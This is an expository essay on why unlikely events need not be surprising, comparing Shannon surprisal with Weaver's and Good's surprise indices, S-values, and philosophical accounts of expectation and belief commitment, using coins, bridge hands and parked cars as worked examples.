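# Why an unlikely event need not be a surprising one: expectation, belief commitment and the limits of Shannon information

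## Unlikely, unexpected, surprising: the ideas needed

Surprise is the brief reaction people have when something goes against what they believed or expected. Psychologists and philosophers have described it for centuries, and since the mid-twentieth century researchers in several fields have also tried to measure it. The best-known measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It depends only on the event's probability, and less probable events score higher.

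Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, use two examples to argue that an unlikely event need not be surprising. In the first, you park at a shopping mall next to a green BMW X3 whose number plate contains a 5. Beforehand you would have called this very unlikely, yet it doesn't surprise you at all. In the second, you see the same little red car in the same space at work every morning, but today a green BMW is there instead. You might well be surprised, mainly because you expected the red car rather than because of the BMW's make, colour or plate.

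The three researchers, who study how brains learn, attribute the difference to your prior beliefs. You had a belief about the neighbouring car at work but none at the mall, so no car at the mall could contradict it. They conclude that something can be unexpected only for a person who is "committed to a belief about what to expect". If they are right, low probability is not enough for surprise, and a measure of surprise must also include something about the observer's state of mind, though it is hard to say what.

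In everyday speech, people use *unlikely*, *unexpected* and *surprising* interchangeably. An event is *unlikely* for an observer who gives it a low probability. It is *unexpected* when it goes against something the observer was committed to expect, and *surprising* when it produces the feeling of surprise. The BMW at the mall is unlikely, but it is neither unexpected nor surprising. *Unanticipated* is a better word for things that had not crossed one's mind, which include the BMW and nearly everything else one sees in a day.

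People do notice the difference between these words when pressed. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a questionnaire about chance finds on social media, includes interviews about how participants understood its wording. One participant, who follows a hotel that keeps posting surprising pictures, said, "for me that is no surprise, but it is unexpected sometimes". Another assumed that anything unexpected must also be surprising. The hotel's follower has probably come to expect odd pictures without knowing which one will come next, so each picture is unanticipated but doesn't contradict what they expect.

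Researchers blur these words too. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) faults Shannon's measure for using the unlikely as a stand-in for the unexpected. Psychologists often use "unexpected" more broadly than Faraji and colleagues do. *Surprise*, an encyclopedia article by Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012), applies it to anything that clashes with a belief, including a belief about the past (we learn that the train has already left) or about something timeless (we learn that a theorem follows from these axioms after all). The article also separates two kinds of clash. In the first, Mary is waiting for Bob, hears a knock and sees Bill. Bill is *misexpected*, because Mary had a definite belief about who was at the door. In the second, Mary expects nobody but thinks Bill is at a conference abroad, and Bill walks in. She had no belief about who would come to her door, but her belief about where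 Bill was is enough for her to be surprised. So a person can be committed to a belief without thinking about it at the time. The red car at work could be a case of either kind.

### The feeling and the numbers

Felt surprise is a psychological fact about a person, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Reisenzein and colleagues call self-report the most direct indicator, typically a rating from 0 ("not at all surprised") to 10 ("extremely surprised"). Facial expressions are less reliable. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017) reviews experiments in which researchers repeat a stimulus until people expect it, then change it without warning. Most participants report surprise, but only about 10% show even part of the classic expression of raised eyebrows, wide eyes and dropped jaw. For highly surprising quiz answers, the figure is about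 30%.

Startle is also distinct from surprise. It is a reflex to sudden, intense input such as a pistol shot, and its first signs appear about 40 milliseconds after the noise, whereas surprise takes at least 200 to 300 milliseconds. A bang you have been warned about can still make you jump, even though it doesn't surprise you.

Proposed measures of surprise are distinct from the feeling itself. Each is a quantity computed from probabilities, and whether it tracks the feeling has to be tested by experiment. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, found no agreed definition and compared 18 mathematical ones. In their example, you open the curtains and see fresh snow after a forecast of warm sunshine. You might be surprised because your expectation was wrong, or because you now have to trust the forecast less. A measure based on the first explanation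 depends on how improbable the snow was, while one based on the second depends on how much your opinion of the forecast has changed.

An event can be very improbable and still change people's opinions very little. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (Rovetta, 2026) gives an example from football. A player whom everyone thinks poor scores with a spectacular bicycle kick. The goal was very improbable, but the spectators may put it down to chance and go on thinking the player poor. The goal then rates high on a measure of improbability and close to zero on a measure of changed opinion, even though it excited the spectators.

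Some authors avoid the difficulty by redefining the word. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) say that by "surprise" they mean the conditions that cause the emotion, not the emotion itself. That is a reasonable choice for people who build learning systems, but it means a quantity can be called "surprise" without anyone having checked it against what people feel.

### One coin, three possible biases

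Nearly all the proposed measures use the same few mathematical tools, and a single coin is enough to introduce them.

The first idea is probability, meaning an observer's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. If Anna would accept an even bet on either side of a coin, then heads has probability one half for her, whatever the coin is like. Many statisticians instead use the word for how often a result would occur over many repetitions. The observer's own probability is the one that matters for surprise, since someone who loaded the coin will not be surprised by how it lands.

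The Shannon surprise of an event, measured in *bits*, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the observer gave it. A coin known to be fair landing heads has a Shannon surprise of one bit. Each further bit halves the probability, so an event of 10 bits is as improbable as ten heads in a row from that coin.

Invented but plausible figures can illustrate the car park example. Suppose one car in 2,000 at the mall is a green X3. About a third of four-digit number plates contain a 5, so seeing a green X3 with a 5 in its plate has a probability of roughly 1 in 5,800, or 12.5 bits of Shannon surprise. At work, suppose you give a probability of 1% to finding any car but the red one in its space. Finding another car there then has a Shannon surprise of 6.6 bits. The event at the mall, which did not surprise you, therefore has nearly twice the Shannon surprise of the event at work, which did.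 A defender of Shannon's measure can fairly reply that the two descriptions are not equally detailed. If the event at work is also described down to the make and plate, it comes to about 19 bits, which puts the two events in the right order. But the measure still assigns 12.5 bits of surprise to the event at the mall, when you felt none.

So far each observer has had a single probability for each outcome. That probability usually follows from the observer's opinions about how the world works. In this literature a *model* is a hypothesis definite enough to give a probability to every outcome. Suppose the coin must be one of three kinds, landing heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Each of these possibilities is a model. An observer's *belief distribution* is the set of weights, adding up to 1, that the observer gives to the rival models.

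Anna got her coin from a bank and is fairly sure it is fair. Ben took his from a bag that he knows holds the three kinds in equal numbers.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "heads 25% of the time" | 5% | 33.3% |
| Weight on "heads 50% of the time" | 90% | 33.3% |
| Weight on "heads 75% of the time" | 5% | 33.3% |
| Averaged probability of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Shannon surprise if heads comes up | 1 bit | 1 bit |
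| Entropy of the belief distribution | 0.57 bits | 1.58 bits |

To get from a belief to a prediction, an observer averages over the models. Write θ for a model, π(θ) for the weight the observer gives it, and p(x|θ) for the probability that this model gives to the outcome x. Then

P(x) = Σ p(x|θ) · π(θ),

where the sum runs over all the models. For Anna the probability of heads is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.75, which is 0.5. For Ben it is a third of 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75, which is also 0.5. The two would take exactly the same bets on the next toss, though Anna is nearly sure what sort of coin it is and Ben has no idea.

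*Entropy* gives that difference a size. It is the average Shannon surprise that a distribution leads one to expect:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p.

Entropy is high when probability is spread over many possibilities and zero when one possibility has all of it. The entropy of the next toss is 1 bit for both Anna and Ben, since both give heads and tails a probability of one half. But the entropy of their beliefs about the coin is 0.57 bits for Anna and 1.58 bits for Ben, the maximum for three models. Faraji and colleagues use the entropy of an observer's beliefs to define commitment, with lower entropy meaning greater commitment.

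The last tool compares two distributions with each other. Suppose that p gives the true probabilities and an observer makes predictions with q. On average this observer meets more Shannon surprise than someone who uses p, and the excess is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of p from q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p · log₂(p/q).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is zero between Anna's and Ben's predictions for the next toss, but it is 1.02 bits between their beliefs about the coin if Anna's belief comes first and 1.35 bits if Ben's does.

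The order matters because the average is weighted by the first distribution. Ben puts two thirds of his weight on biased coins, which Anna thinks improbable, so those terms are large when his belief comes first. If Anna ruled out biased coins altogether, the divergence would be 1.58 bits with her belief first and infinite with Ben's first, because he allows for something she holds to be impossible. The order therefore also matters in measures of surprise that compare two distributions, and the proposed measures differ in which they put first.

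Anna and Ben also show why the choice of measure matters. Modirshanechi and colleagues sort the 18 measures by how much of the observer's belief each one uses. Some, including Shannon surprise, use only the averaged probability of what happened, so they must give Anna and Ben the same value when the coin lands heads, however much their beliefs differ. Others use the whole belief distribution and can give them different values. Faraji and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two imaginary observers who make identical predictions, although one has a narrow belief about the underlying models and the other a wide one. Under Faraji and colleagues' measure, the observer with the narrow belief is more surprised.

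Neither Anna nor Ben is likely to feel anything when an ordinary coin lands heads once, so the example cannot show which kind of measure is closer to the feeling of surprise. Their beliefs do affect their predictions from the second toss on, though. After seeing heads, each of them should apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight of every model by the probability that model gave to heads and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Ben's weights move to 17%, 33% and 50%, and he now gives heads a 58% probability on the next toss. Anna's weights barely move, and she gives it 51%.

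## Shannon information as a measure of surprise

The formula that gave Anna and Ben one bit for heads follows from one demand: when two independent events both happen, their scores should add up. Events are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other, and the probability of both is then the two probabilities multiplied together. If s(p) stands for the score of an event with probability p, the demand is

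s(p · q) = s(p) + s(q).

Suppose also that less probable events score higher, and let an event with probability one half score 1. Two heads in a row must then score 2, three must score 3, and so on. An event with probability 0.707 must score one half, because two independent events of that kind have a joint probability of one half. To find the score of a six on a die, imagine ten sixes in a row. Their probability is 1 in 60,466,176, which lies between 1 in 2²⁵ and 1 in 2²⁶. Ten sixes therefore score between 25 and 26, and one six scores between 2.5 and 2.6. Longer runs narrow the gap as far as you like, and the only function that fits them all is

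s(p) = −log₂ p,

which gives 2.585 bits for the six and 0 for anything certain.

Shannon information uses the logarithm of 1/p, rather than 1/p itself, mainly so that the surprisals of independent events add. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) starts only from the idea that surprise should be great when an outcome is unlikely, which suggests 1/p as the measure. Both measures rank events in the same order, but 1/p gives scores that multiply, so heads on a coin scores 2, a six on a die scores 6, and the pair scores 12. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, a result also derived in *Leveraged Learning* (2026).

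The derivation of Shannon's measure requires that the information from independent events add up. This requirement is plainly right for the length of messages, since two unrelated telegrams take as long to send as the first plus the second. Applying it to feelings of surprise is a guess, because a person who has two unrelated surprises in one afternoon may or may not feel the sum of them, and the derivation provides no evidence either way.

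### What the measure is good for

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, was concerned with message length. He treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and set its meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, explained to general readers that a message heavy with meaning and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. Shannon's reasons for choosing a logarithm were also practical. Adding one relay to a device doubles its possible states and adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number, and it seems natural that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one.

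Shannon was mainly interested in the average, entropy, rather than the score of a single event. He required a measure of uncertainty to vary smoothly with the probabilities, to grow with the number of outcomes when they are equally likely, and to give the same total whether a choice is made in one step or two. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. The total is the same if a fair coin toss decides whether the first outcome occurs (1 bit) and, if it doesn't, a second choice is made between the other two at odds of 2 to 1 (0.92 bits, needed half the time). Shannon proved that only entropy, up to the choice of unit, meets all three requirements. He played the theorem down, saying that it lent the definition some plausibility but that the real justification would lie in what one could do with the definition.

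In coding, the Shannon surprise of an event is the amount of space it should take up in an efficient code. Suppose a source sends four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their Shannon surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly those lengths. The average message then takes 1.75 digits instead of the 2 that equal-length code words would need, and 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source. Shannon proved that, in general, the average length can be brought as close to the entropy as one likes, but never below it. Morse code already used this idea by representing E, the most common letter in English, with a single dot.

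Shannon surprise is also well suited to scoring forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 70%, and receives a penalty equal to the Shannon surprise of the actual weather under the announced probability. Given that belief, the expected penalty is 0.88 bits for announcing 70%, 1.10 bits for announcing 90% and 1 bit for announcing 50%. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster announces the probability they believe, and any other announcement raises it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the believed and announced probabilities. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic score of this kind in 1952. According to *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (Williamson, Almond and Mislevy, 2013), Good included a correction to stop forecasters from gaining in the long run by merely repeating the average frequency.

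Engineers evaluate programs that predict text by averaging the Shannon surprise of each word, given the words before it, over a large body of writing. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains that this average is the basis of perplexity, the standard quality score.

Finally, Shannon surprise ranks outcomes sensibly for one observer with a fixed belief. If you think candidate A will very probably win an election, B might, and C is very unlikely to, then C's victory should surprise you most, and it has the highest Shannon surprise. Faraji and colleagues reject Shannon's measure as a full account of surprise, but they still require of their own measure that, at the same level of commitment, surprise should fall as the event becomes more likely.

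The probability in Shannon's measure has to be the observer's own, given everything they know at the time. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Shannon surprise relative to a cue, such as the weather forecast, and let the probability include the chance that the environment has abruptly changed. If you give snow a probability of 80% after a forecast of snow and 0.5% after a forecast of warm sunshine, the same snowfall scores 0.3 bits after the first forecast and 7.6 bits after the second. The complaint in *Human Perception of Surprise* that Shannon's measure ignores people's prior beliefs is therefore only partly fair. It applies to versions that take probabilities from word counts in a large body of text, which are the same for every reader. A version that uses the reader's own probabilities does reflect their prior beliefs, though not how firmly they hold them.

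### How a code length came to be called surprise

Shannon described entropy as a measure of information, choice and uncertainty. Edward Samson used the word "surprisal" for minus the logarithm of a probability in a 1951 report for the Air Force Cambridge Research Center, and Myron Tribus, an American engineer, brought the term into physics with his textbook *Thermostatics and Thermodynamics* (1961). According to *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014), Tribus interpreted the quantity as the surprise of an observation, reasoning that relatively rare events are more surprising.

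The name "surprisal" has encouraged people to treat bits as something they feel. UMSL's *Examples of Surprisal*, a university teaching page, describes one bit as the feeling of calling heads and being right, and 24 bits as closer to the experience of winning the lottery.

The word "surprise" can mislead readers of neuroscience in a similar way. According to Karl Friston's free-energy theory, living things act and perceive so as to minimise surprise, which here means the Shannon surprise of their sensory input under their own model of the world, not astonishment. An organism usually cannot calculate this number directly, so in the theory it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. A fish on a riverbank is in a state of high surprise in this sense, whatever it feels, because fish are seldom on riverbanks.

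### A bridge hand scores 39 bits

In the card game bridge, each of four players receives 13 cards from a pack of 52. There are 635,013,559,600 possible hands, all equally probable in a fair deal, so any hand has a Shannon surprise of 39.2 bits. On the teaching page's scale, winning the lottery is 24 bits, so a particular bridge hand is nearly 38,000 times less probable than a lottery win. Someone who plays 24 deals in an evening accumulates 941 bits without seeing anything remarkable.

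The player may know the odds and still not be surprised by an ordinary mixture of cards, so misjudged probabilities need not be the explanation. The same problem arises with television static, where each frame is far less probable than a bridge hand yet unsurprising. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. The system is random but completely understood, yet each throw gets a high score because it lands on one spot among so many. The paper criticizes Shannon surprise for tracking statistical rarity rather than any gain in knowledge.

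The teaching page's example suggests what Shannon information leaves out, because the feeling it describes comes after the player has *called* heads. If a player announced thirteen particular cards and then received them, everyone at the table would be astonished, but that deal has the same probability whether or not anyone has announced it.

### The score depends on the description

Even the figure of 39.2 bits depends on describing the event as "these thirteen cards arrived", and a person could describe the same deal more coarsely or more finely. Players often care mainly about how many cards they hold in each suit. A table on Bridgewebs, a site for bridge clubs, lists 66,905,856,160 hands with four cards in one suit and three in each of the others, a little over a tenth of all hands. It also includes a "freakness" grade for each pattern, which is zero for this one.

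| Description of one and the same deal | Shannon surprise |
|---|---|
| I received thirteen cards | 0 bits |
| I received four cards in one suit and three in each of the others | 3.2 bits |
| I received exactly these thirteen cards | 39.2 bits |
| I received exactly these thirteen cards, in this order | 71.7 bits |
| The whole pack lay in exactly this order | 225.6 bits |

All five descriptions are true at once, and the player is equally unsurprised under each. The Shannon information of the green BMW in the car park also depends on how the car is described. It was 12.5 bits for a green BMW with a 5 in its plate, but Faraji and colleagues also draw the car with the full plate 7259, which raises the figure to 24.3 bits if every four-digit plate is equally common.

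Shannon information has no upper limit for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a target 34 centimetres across. Recording its position to the nearest millimetre gives about 16.5 bits, recording it to the nearest tenth of a millimetre gives 23.1, and every further decimal place adds another 6.6. By this measure, the same throw is more surprising when its position is recorded more precisely.

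This was not a problem for Shannon, because engineers fix the set of possible messages when they design a system. Sender and receiver agree beforehand that the symbols are, say, the 32 characters of a teletype machine, so each symbol has one definite Shannon surprise. A person looking at a car park or a hand of cards has no such fixed set of possibilities. One can stipulate how much detail to include in describing the event, but that choice then supplies most of the explanation of why the event is or is not surprising.

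### Weaver's index and Good's

Shannon information depends on how outcomes are described, but some apparent disagreements about it can still be resolved. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* says that a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally probable, maximises average surprise. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* uses the same formula but says that this distribution has the least surprise, because no value can be relatively more surprising than another. Both claims are reasonable, since the lectures consider the size of each score and the other paper considers how the scores compare with one another.

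Warren Weaver, the mathematician who introduced Shannon's theory to general readers, had made the comparison precise in 1948, in an article called "Probability, Rarity, Interest, and Surprise". Weaver's view, as Williamson and colleagues summarise it, is that a surprising event must be rare but a rare event need not be surprising: what counts is whether its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the other things that could have happened. The surprise index of outcome i is

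W = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) / pᵢ.

The sum in the numerator is the average probability of the outcome that occurs, because each outcome's probability is weighted by how often that outcome occurs. Dividing this average by pᵢ gives how many times less probable the actual outcome was than the average. If there are N equally probable outcomes, the sum and each pᵢ are both 1/N, so the index is 1 however large N is.

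Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the example of the number of legs a randomly chosen person has. Nearly everyone has two, so the numerator of the surprise index is close to 1. The index is therefore close to 1 for two legs and large for any other number.

Weaver could not work out the sum for some common distributions, including the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. He called the sum "a dreadfully sticky mess". Raymond Redheffer solved the Poisson case in 1951. For a large average λ, the sum is about 1/(2√(πλ)). If a shop gets an average of 100 customers an hour, the probability of exactly 100 in a given hour is only 4%. That is a Shannon surprise of 4.6 bits, but the Weaver index is 0.7, so the most common count is less surprising than a typical one. For 130 customers, the Shannon surprise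 is 10.8 bits and the index is 49.

Good took up the idea in the 1950s, and Williamson and colleagues date the logarithmic surprise index to 1954. Weaver's sum is an ordinary average of probabilities. Good's version uses the geometric average, which one gets by averaging the logarithms, and then takes the logarithm of the whole ratio. The result is

G = −log₂ pᵢ − H,

which is the Shannon surprise of what happened minus the entropy. It is zero for every outcome of a uniform distribution, positive for outcomes less probable than usual and negative for more probable ones. Its average over all outcomes is always zero, so nobody with accurate probabilities can expect to be surprised on balance. *Mutual Information Surprise* describes a close relative called residual information surprise, which subtracts the smallest Shannon surprise that any outcome could have had. On the dartboard every spot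 scores zero.

A coin that lands on its edge once in 6,000 throws illustrates the two indices. Heads and tails each have a probability of 49.99%. The squares of the three probabilities add up to 0.4998, and dividing this by 1/6,000 gives the edge a Weaver index of 2,999. The edge has a Shannon surprise of 12.55 bits and the entropy of a throw is 1.002 bits, so Good's index, the difference between them, is 11.5 bits. The table compares the coin with the car at the shopping mall, assuming for simplicity that the cars there come in 2,000 equally common combinations of model and colour.

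| Event | Shannon surprise | Weaver's index | Good's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | 1.0 bits | 1.0 | 0.0 bits |
| Coin lands on its edge | 12.6 bits | 2,999 | 11.5 bits |
| Green X3 with a 5 in its plate, at the mall | 12.5 bits | 1.6 | 0.6 bits |
| An ordinary bridge hand | 39.2 bits | 1.0 | 0.0 bits |
| Thirteen spades | 39.2 bits | 1.0 | 0.0 bits |

The coin on its edge and the car at the mall have nearly the same Shannon information. Most people would be surprised by the coin but not by the car, and both indices separate the two by a wide margin. They also correctly assign no surprise to the ordinary bridge hand.

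Such indices have uses beyond puzzles. Williamson and colleagues tested Weaver's index, Good's 1952 score and a third measure as ways of finding mistakes in the probability models behind educational tests. They simulated 1,000 examinees from an invented model of doctors' skills, introduced errors such as a missing skill, and checked whether the observed results became more surprising than expected under the faulty model. They concluded that the measures have potential for finding such errors.

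### Thirteen spades

The last row of the table doesn't describe how people react. Time's *158,753,000,000 to 1* tells of a prank in which East stacks the pack while North is out of the room. North comes back, picks up all thirteen spades, gasps and bids a grand slam, and East goes to the telephone. Science News' *Thirteen Spades* calculates that if ten million American players each dealt 20 hands a day, one of them could expect to deal a hand of thirteen spades in about eight years and eight months. The expected wait for any other hand named in advance is exactly as long, but newspapers don't report those hands.

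A measure of surprise based only on the probabilities of the hands cannot distinguish a hand of all spades from any other specific hand, because all are equally probable. Explaining why such patterns surprise us takes more than the probabilities of outcomes under a fair deal. One clue is that many people suspect such hands are hoaxes.

Sorting the hands into groups first does not rescue the indices. Time's headline groups them without comment. Its odds are for a hand all in *one* suit, whichever the suit, which is four times as likely as thirteen spades. If the four one-suited hands form one group and all the others a second, the one-suited group has a Weaver index of about 159 billion. But if last Tuesday's dull hand forms one group and every other hand a second, last Tuesday's hand has an index of 635 billion. Weaver's index corrects for the number and probabilities of the alternatives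 only once somebody has listed them, so, like Shannon surprise, it depends on how they are listed.

Nor do the indices distinguish Anna from Ben: heads scores 1 on Weaver's index and 0 bits on Good's for both of them.

### The dispute over S-values

Statisticians have recently been arguing about the word "surprise" in connection with p-values. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if a hypothesis and the other assumptions of the analysis are true. Its *S-value* is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A p-value of 0.05, the traditional threshold for "statistical significance", gives an S-value of 4.3 bits, slightly more than the 4 bits for getting four heads in four tosses of a fair coin.

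Converting p-values to bits of Shannon information puts them on a scale where equal differences represent equal amounts of information. Rovetta points out that going from p = 0.04 to p = 0.01 adds two bits, while going from 0.94 to 0.91 adds only about 0.05, although both steps are 0.03 wide. Zad Rafi and Sander Greenland proposed in 2020 that researchers replace "confidence" and "significance" with "compatibility" and "surprise", and Greenland and two colleagues used "Surprise!" as the title of a 2021 article on the subject.

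Rovetta (2025), in *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference*, had doubts about the word "surprise" because it names a human sensation that differs from person to person. Readers might misunderstand it as they had misunderstood "significance", which many took to mean practical importance. But Rovetta also defended the term, because comparing a result with s heads in a row gives it a definite meaning that anyone can grasp. The comparison needs no universal scale of surprise, only that s + 1 heads be more surprising than s. How many heads it takes to make someone suspect the coin depends on the stakes, perhaps four or five if they are only curious, and seven or eight if a false accusation would have serious consequences.

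By 2026 Rovetta had become more cautious. The later paper calls the Shannon-type use of "surprise" perfectly defensible in itself but advises against using it routinely where misunderstandings could do serious harm, as in clinical research. The concern is that people go on to call a *hypothesis* surprising. If a patient improves markedly after a treatment, the hypothesis that the treatment does nothing gets a high S-value, and one may say that the hypothesis is surprising in view of the data. A reader can easily take this to mean that the hypothesis is improbable, which confuses the probability of the data given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Rovetta had used this language in earlier papers, so the advice is partly a self-correction.

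Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what to call them. The names also need caution because an online glossary entry, *s value index self information surprisal*, gives S-value, surprisal and Shannon information as names of one index. They share a formula, but the probability that goes into it can differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. Under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, the exact sequence has a Shannon surprise of 100 bits, as does every other sequence of 100 tosses. The event "exactly 60 heads" has 6.5 bits. The S-value for a bias towards heads is 5.1 bits, because it uses the probability of 60 heads *or more*.

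This makes the S-value a better candidate for a measure of surprise than the plain Shannon surprise of the data, since it uses a fixed description, "at least as extreme as this". It even works for bridge hands if the statistician counts spades. A hand with three spades then gets an S-value of 0.5 bits, because 70% of hands have three or more, while thirteen spades gets the full 39.2 bits. But the statistician has to choose to count spades, and should do so before seeing the cards. If the statistician had instead counted red cards, with more red cards being more extreme, thirteen spades would have had an S-value of zero. The hand surprised North, who had not chosen what to count before picking it up.

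## What it takes to expect something

North was not thinking about spades before picking up the hand, but the hand still came as a shock. So if surprise comes from a violated expectation, people must be able to expect things they are not thinking about. That makes it hard to say what someone expects at a given moment, and the case for commitment depends on being able to say it.

### Three states of mind

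"I didn't expect that" can describe two different states. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, distinguish expecting that something will not happen from not expecting it. You can expect an event to happen, as you expect the red car every morning at work. You can expect it not to happen, as you expect no green BMW in the red car's place. Or you can have no expectation either way, as at the shopping mall. An event is unexpected in the strong sense only if you expected it not to happen. If you had no expectation about it, it is merely unanticipated.

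A person can expect something without a good reason. Baras and Na'aman imagine Guy, who wakes up with an inexplicable hunch that he will run into Abigail, a childhood friend he hasn't seen for years. He takes the hunch for an omen, and later that day he meets her on the subway. They argue that surprise would be out of place because Guy was expecting her, though it would have been the right reaction if he had not had the hunch.

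Lacking an expectation about an event doesn't require giving it any particular probability. Someone who has bought half the tickets in a lottery gives winning a probability of 50% and should expect neither to win nor to lose. The driver at the mall gives a green X3 with a 5 in its plate a probability of about 1 in 5,800 and has no expectation about it either.

### The argument for commitment

The remark by Faraji and colleagues that only a committed person can find something unexpected is one step in an argument against equating surprise with low probability:

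1. An event surprises a person only if it was unexpected for that person.
2. An event is unexpected for a person only if the person was committed to something else.
3. A person can give an event a low probability without being committed to anything else.
4. So an event can have a low probability for a person and still not surprise them.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise linking surprise to the unexpected is close to a definition. Reisenzein and colleagues call surprise "the mental reaction to unexpectedness". The other two premises are more open to dispute.

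Faraji and colleagues rely on *Inside Jokes* (2011), by Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams, for the premise about commitment. The book grew out of an undergraduate thesis that Hurley wrote under Dennett, a philosopher, and Adams, a psychologist, according to Tufts Now's *Everyone’s a Comedian* (2012). In the sentence that Faraji and colleagues quote, the three attribute surprise to events that people had actively ruled out because they were counting on a different outcome.

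Some jokes depend on the listener committing to a belief. In one, two goldfish are in a tank, and one tells the other to man the guns while it drives. The listener hears "goldfish" and assumes a tank of water, then has to correct this on hearing about the guns. A listener who had kept both meanings of "tank" open would have had nothing to correct. *why we laugh* (Bownds, 2011) summarises a book's theory that mirth is the pleasure of discovering a mistake in an active belief that entered the mind covertly. The listener never decided that the tank held water and probably didn't notice assuming it, so a person can be committed to a belief without having chosen it. But a theory of humour is evidence about jokes, which are designed to create a belief and then overturn it, and most surprises are not designed.

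### Is being nearly sure the same as expecting?

There is a serious objection to the premise that low probability can come without commitment, even though the premise looks obvious in the car park example. Before you parked, you would have given a probability of 99.98% to *not* finding a green X3 with a 5 in its plate next to you. If being that sure amounts to expecting, then you expected the car not to be there. Every very unlikely event would then be unexpected, and the argument would fail.

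Lotteries show why a high probability may not be enough for expecting something. Suppose that a lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and that you expect anything with a probability of at least 99%. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so you expect ticket 1 to lose, and likewise each of the others. You also expect one of them to win. These expectations cannot all come true, so every draw would violate one of them. Baras and Na'aman therefore doubt that any simple threshold of probability can turn confidence into expectation. They give the example of John and Lisa Robinson, a Tennessee couple who won $533 million at odds of 292 million to one. Their win has a Shannon surprise of 28.1 bits, yet a stranger reading the news has no reason to be surprised, since somebody was likely to win and the Robinsons were as likely as anyone else. Other theorists, including the economist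 G. L. S. Shackle, concluded that disbelief needs its own scale, separate from probability.

Something can also be highly probable and still unexpected. The infinite sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + ..., whose digits come from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number being the sum of the two before it), is exactly 1/89. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so this fact has a Shannon surprise of 0 bits, but it surprises most people who meet it. Baras and Na'aman concede that someone may use "probability" to mean justified expectation, and that their disagreement with such a person is only about words.

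The sum is also hard to reconcile with the premise about commitment, because very few people have ever held an opinion about how 89 relates to the Fibonacci series.

### Nobody was thinking about bricks

Suppose you are watching television when a brick comes through the window. Maguire and Maguire (2009), in *Investigating the Difference between Surprise and Probability Judgments*, use this case against theories that explain surprise by a contrast between what people expected and what happened. People watching television are not thinking about bricks, so there seems to be no expectation for the brick to contradict. They think most surprises are like this. In their view, people use a general picture of their situation to make sense of events afterward, and the surprise depends on how much of that picture has to change.

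A race or a coin toss invites definite expectations beforehand, but an evening in front of the television doesn't. Foster and Keane, in *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs*, call this the "missing-expectations problem". They quote the artificial intelligence researchers Andrew Ortony and Derek Partridge, who thought it unrealistic that a system with work to do would also be "randomly spawning inferences about unrelated and improbable possibilities".

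The usual reply is that a person can expect something without thinking about it. Baras and Na'aman walk to their office through a botanical garden and pass the same arbutus tree every day. Some days they are absorbed in a philosophical problem and don't think of the tree, but if asked whether it would be round the corner, they would say yes at once. A pink elephant on the path would astonish them, even though they had never thought of one. They conclude that some expectations are only a readiness to answer in a certain way, and that they had expected in this way that there would be no elephant on the path.

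Ortony and Partridge (1987) had already worked out a scheme of this kind in *Surprisingness and Expectation Failure*. Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso (2004) explain it in *Modeling Forms of Surprise in Artificial Agents*, using software agents that explore a simulated town and remember the buildings they have seen.

| What the event conflicts with | Example | Expectation beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
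| An active expectation | The agent predicts that a building is a hotel, and it turns out to be a post office | Yes, already worked out |
| A passive expectation, or assumption | A building has a round window, and the agent can infer from its memories that it would have expected a square or rectangular one | Only implicitly |
| What seems normal after the event | A building has no façade, and the agent has never met such a thing | No |

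In this scheme, a passive expectation is one the observer could have derived from existing knowledge in a few simple steps. An event that contradicts something the observer believes is always true produces the maximum surprise of 1, whether the expectation was active or passive. An event that contradicts something the observer believes is only usually true produces less surprise, and less still if the expectation was passive.

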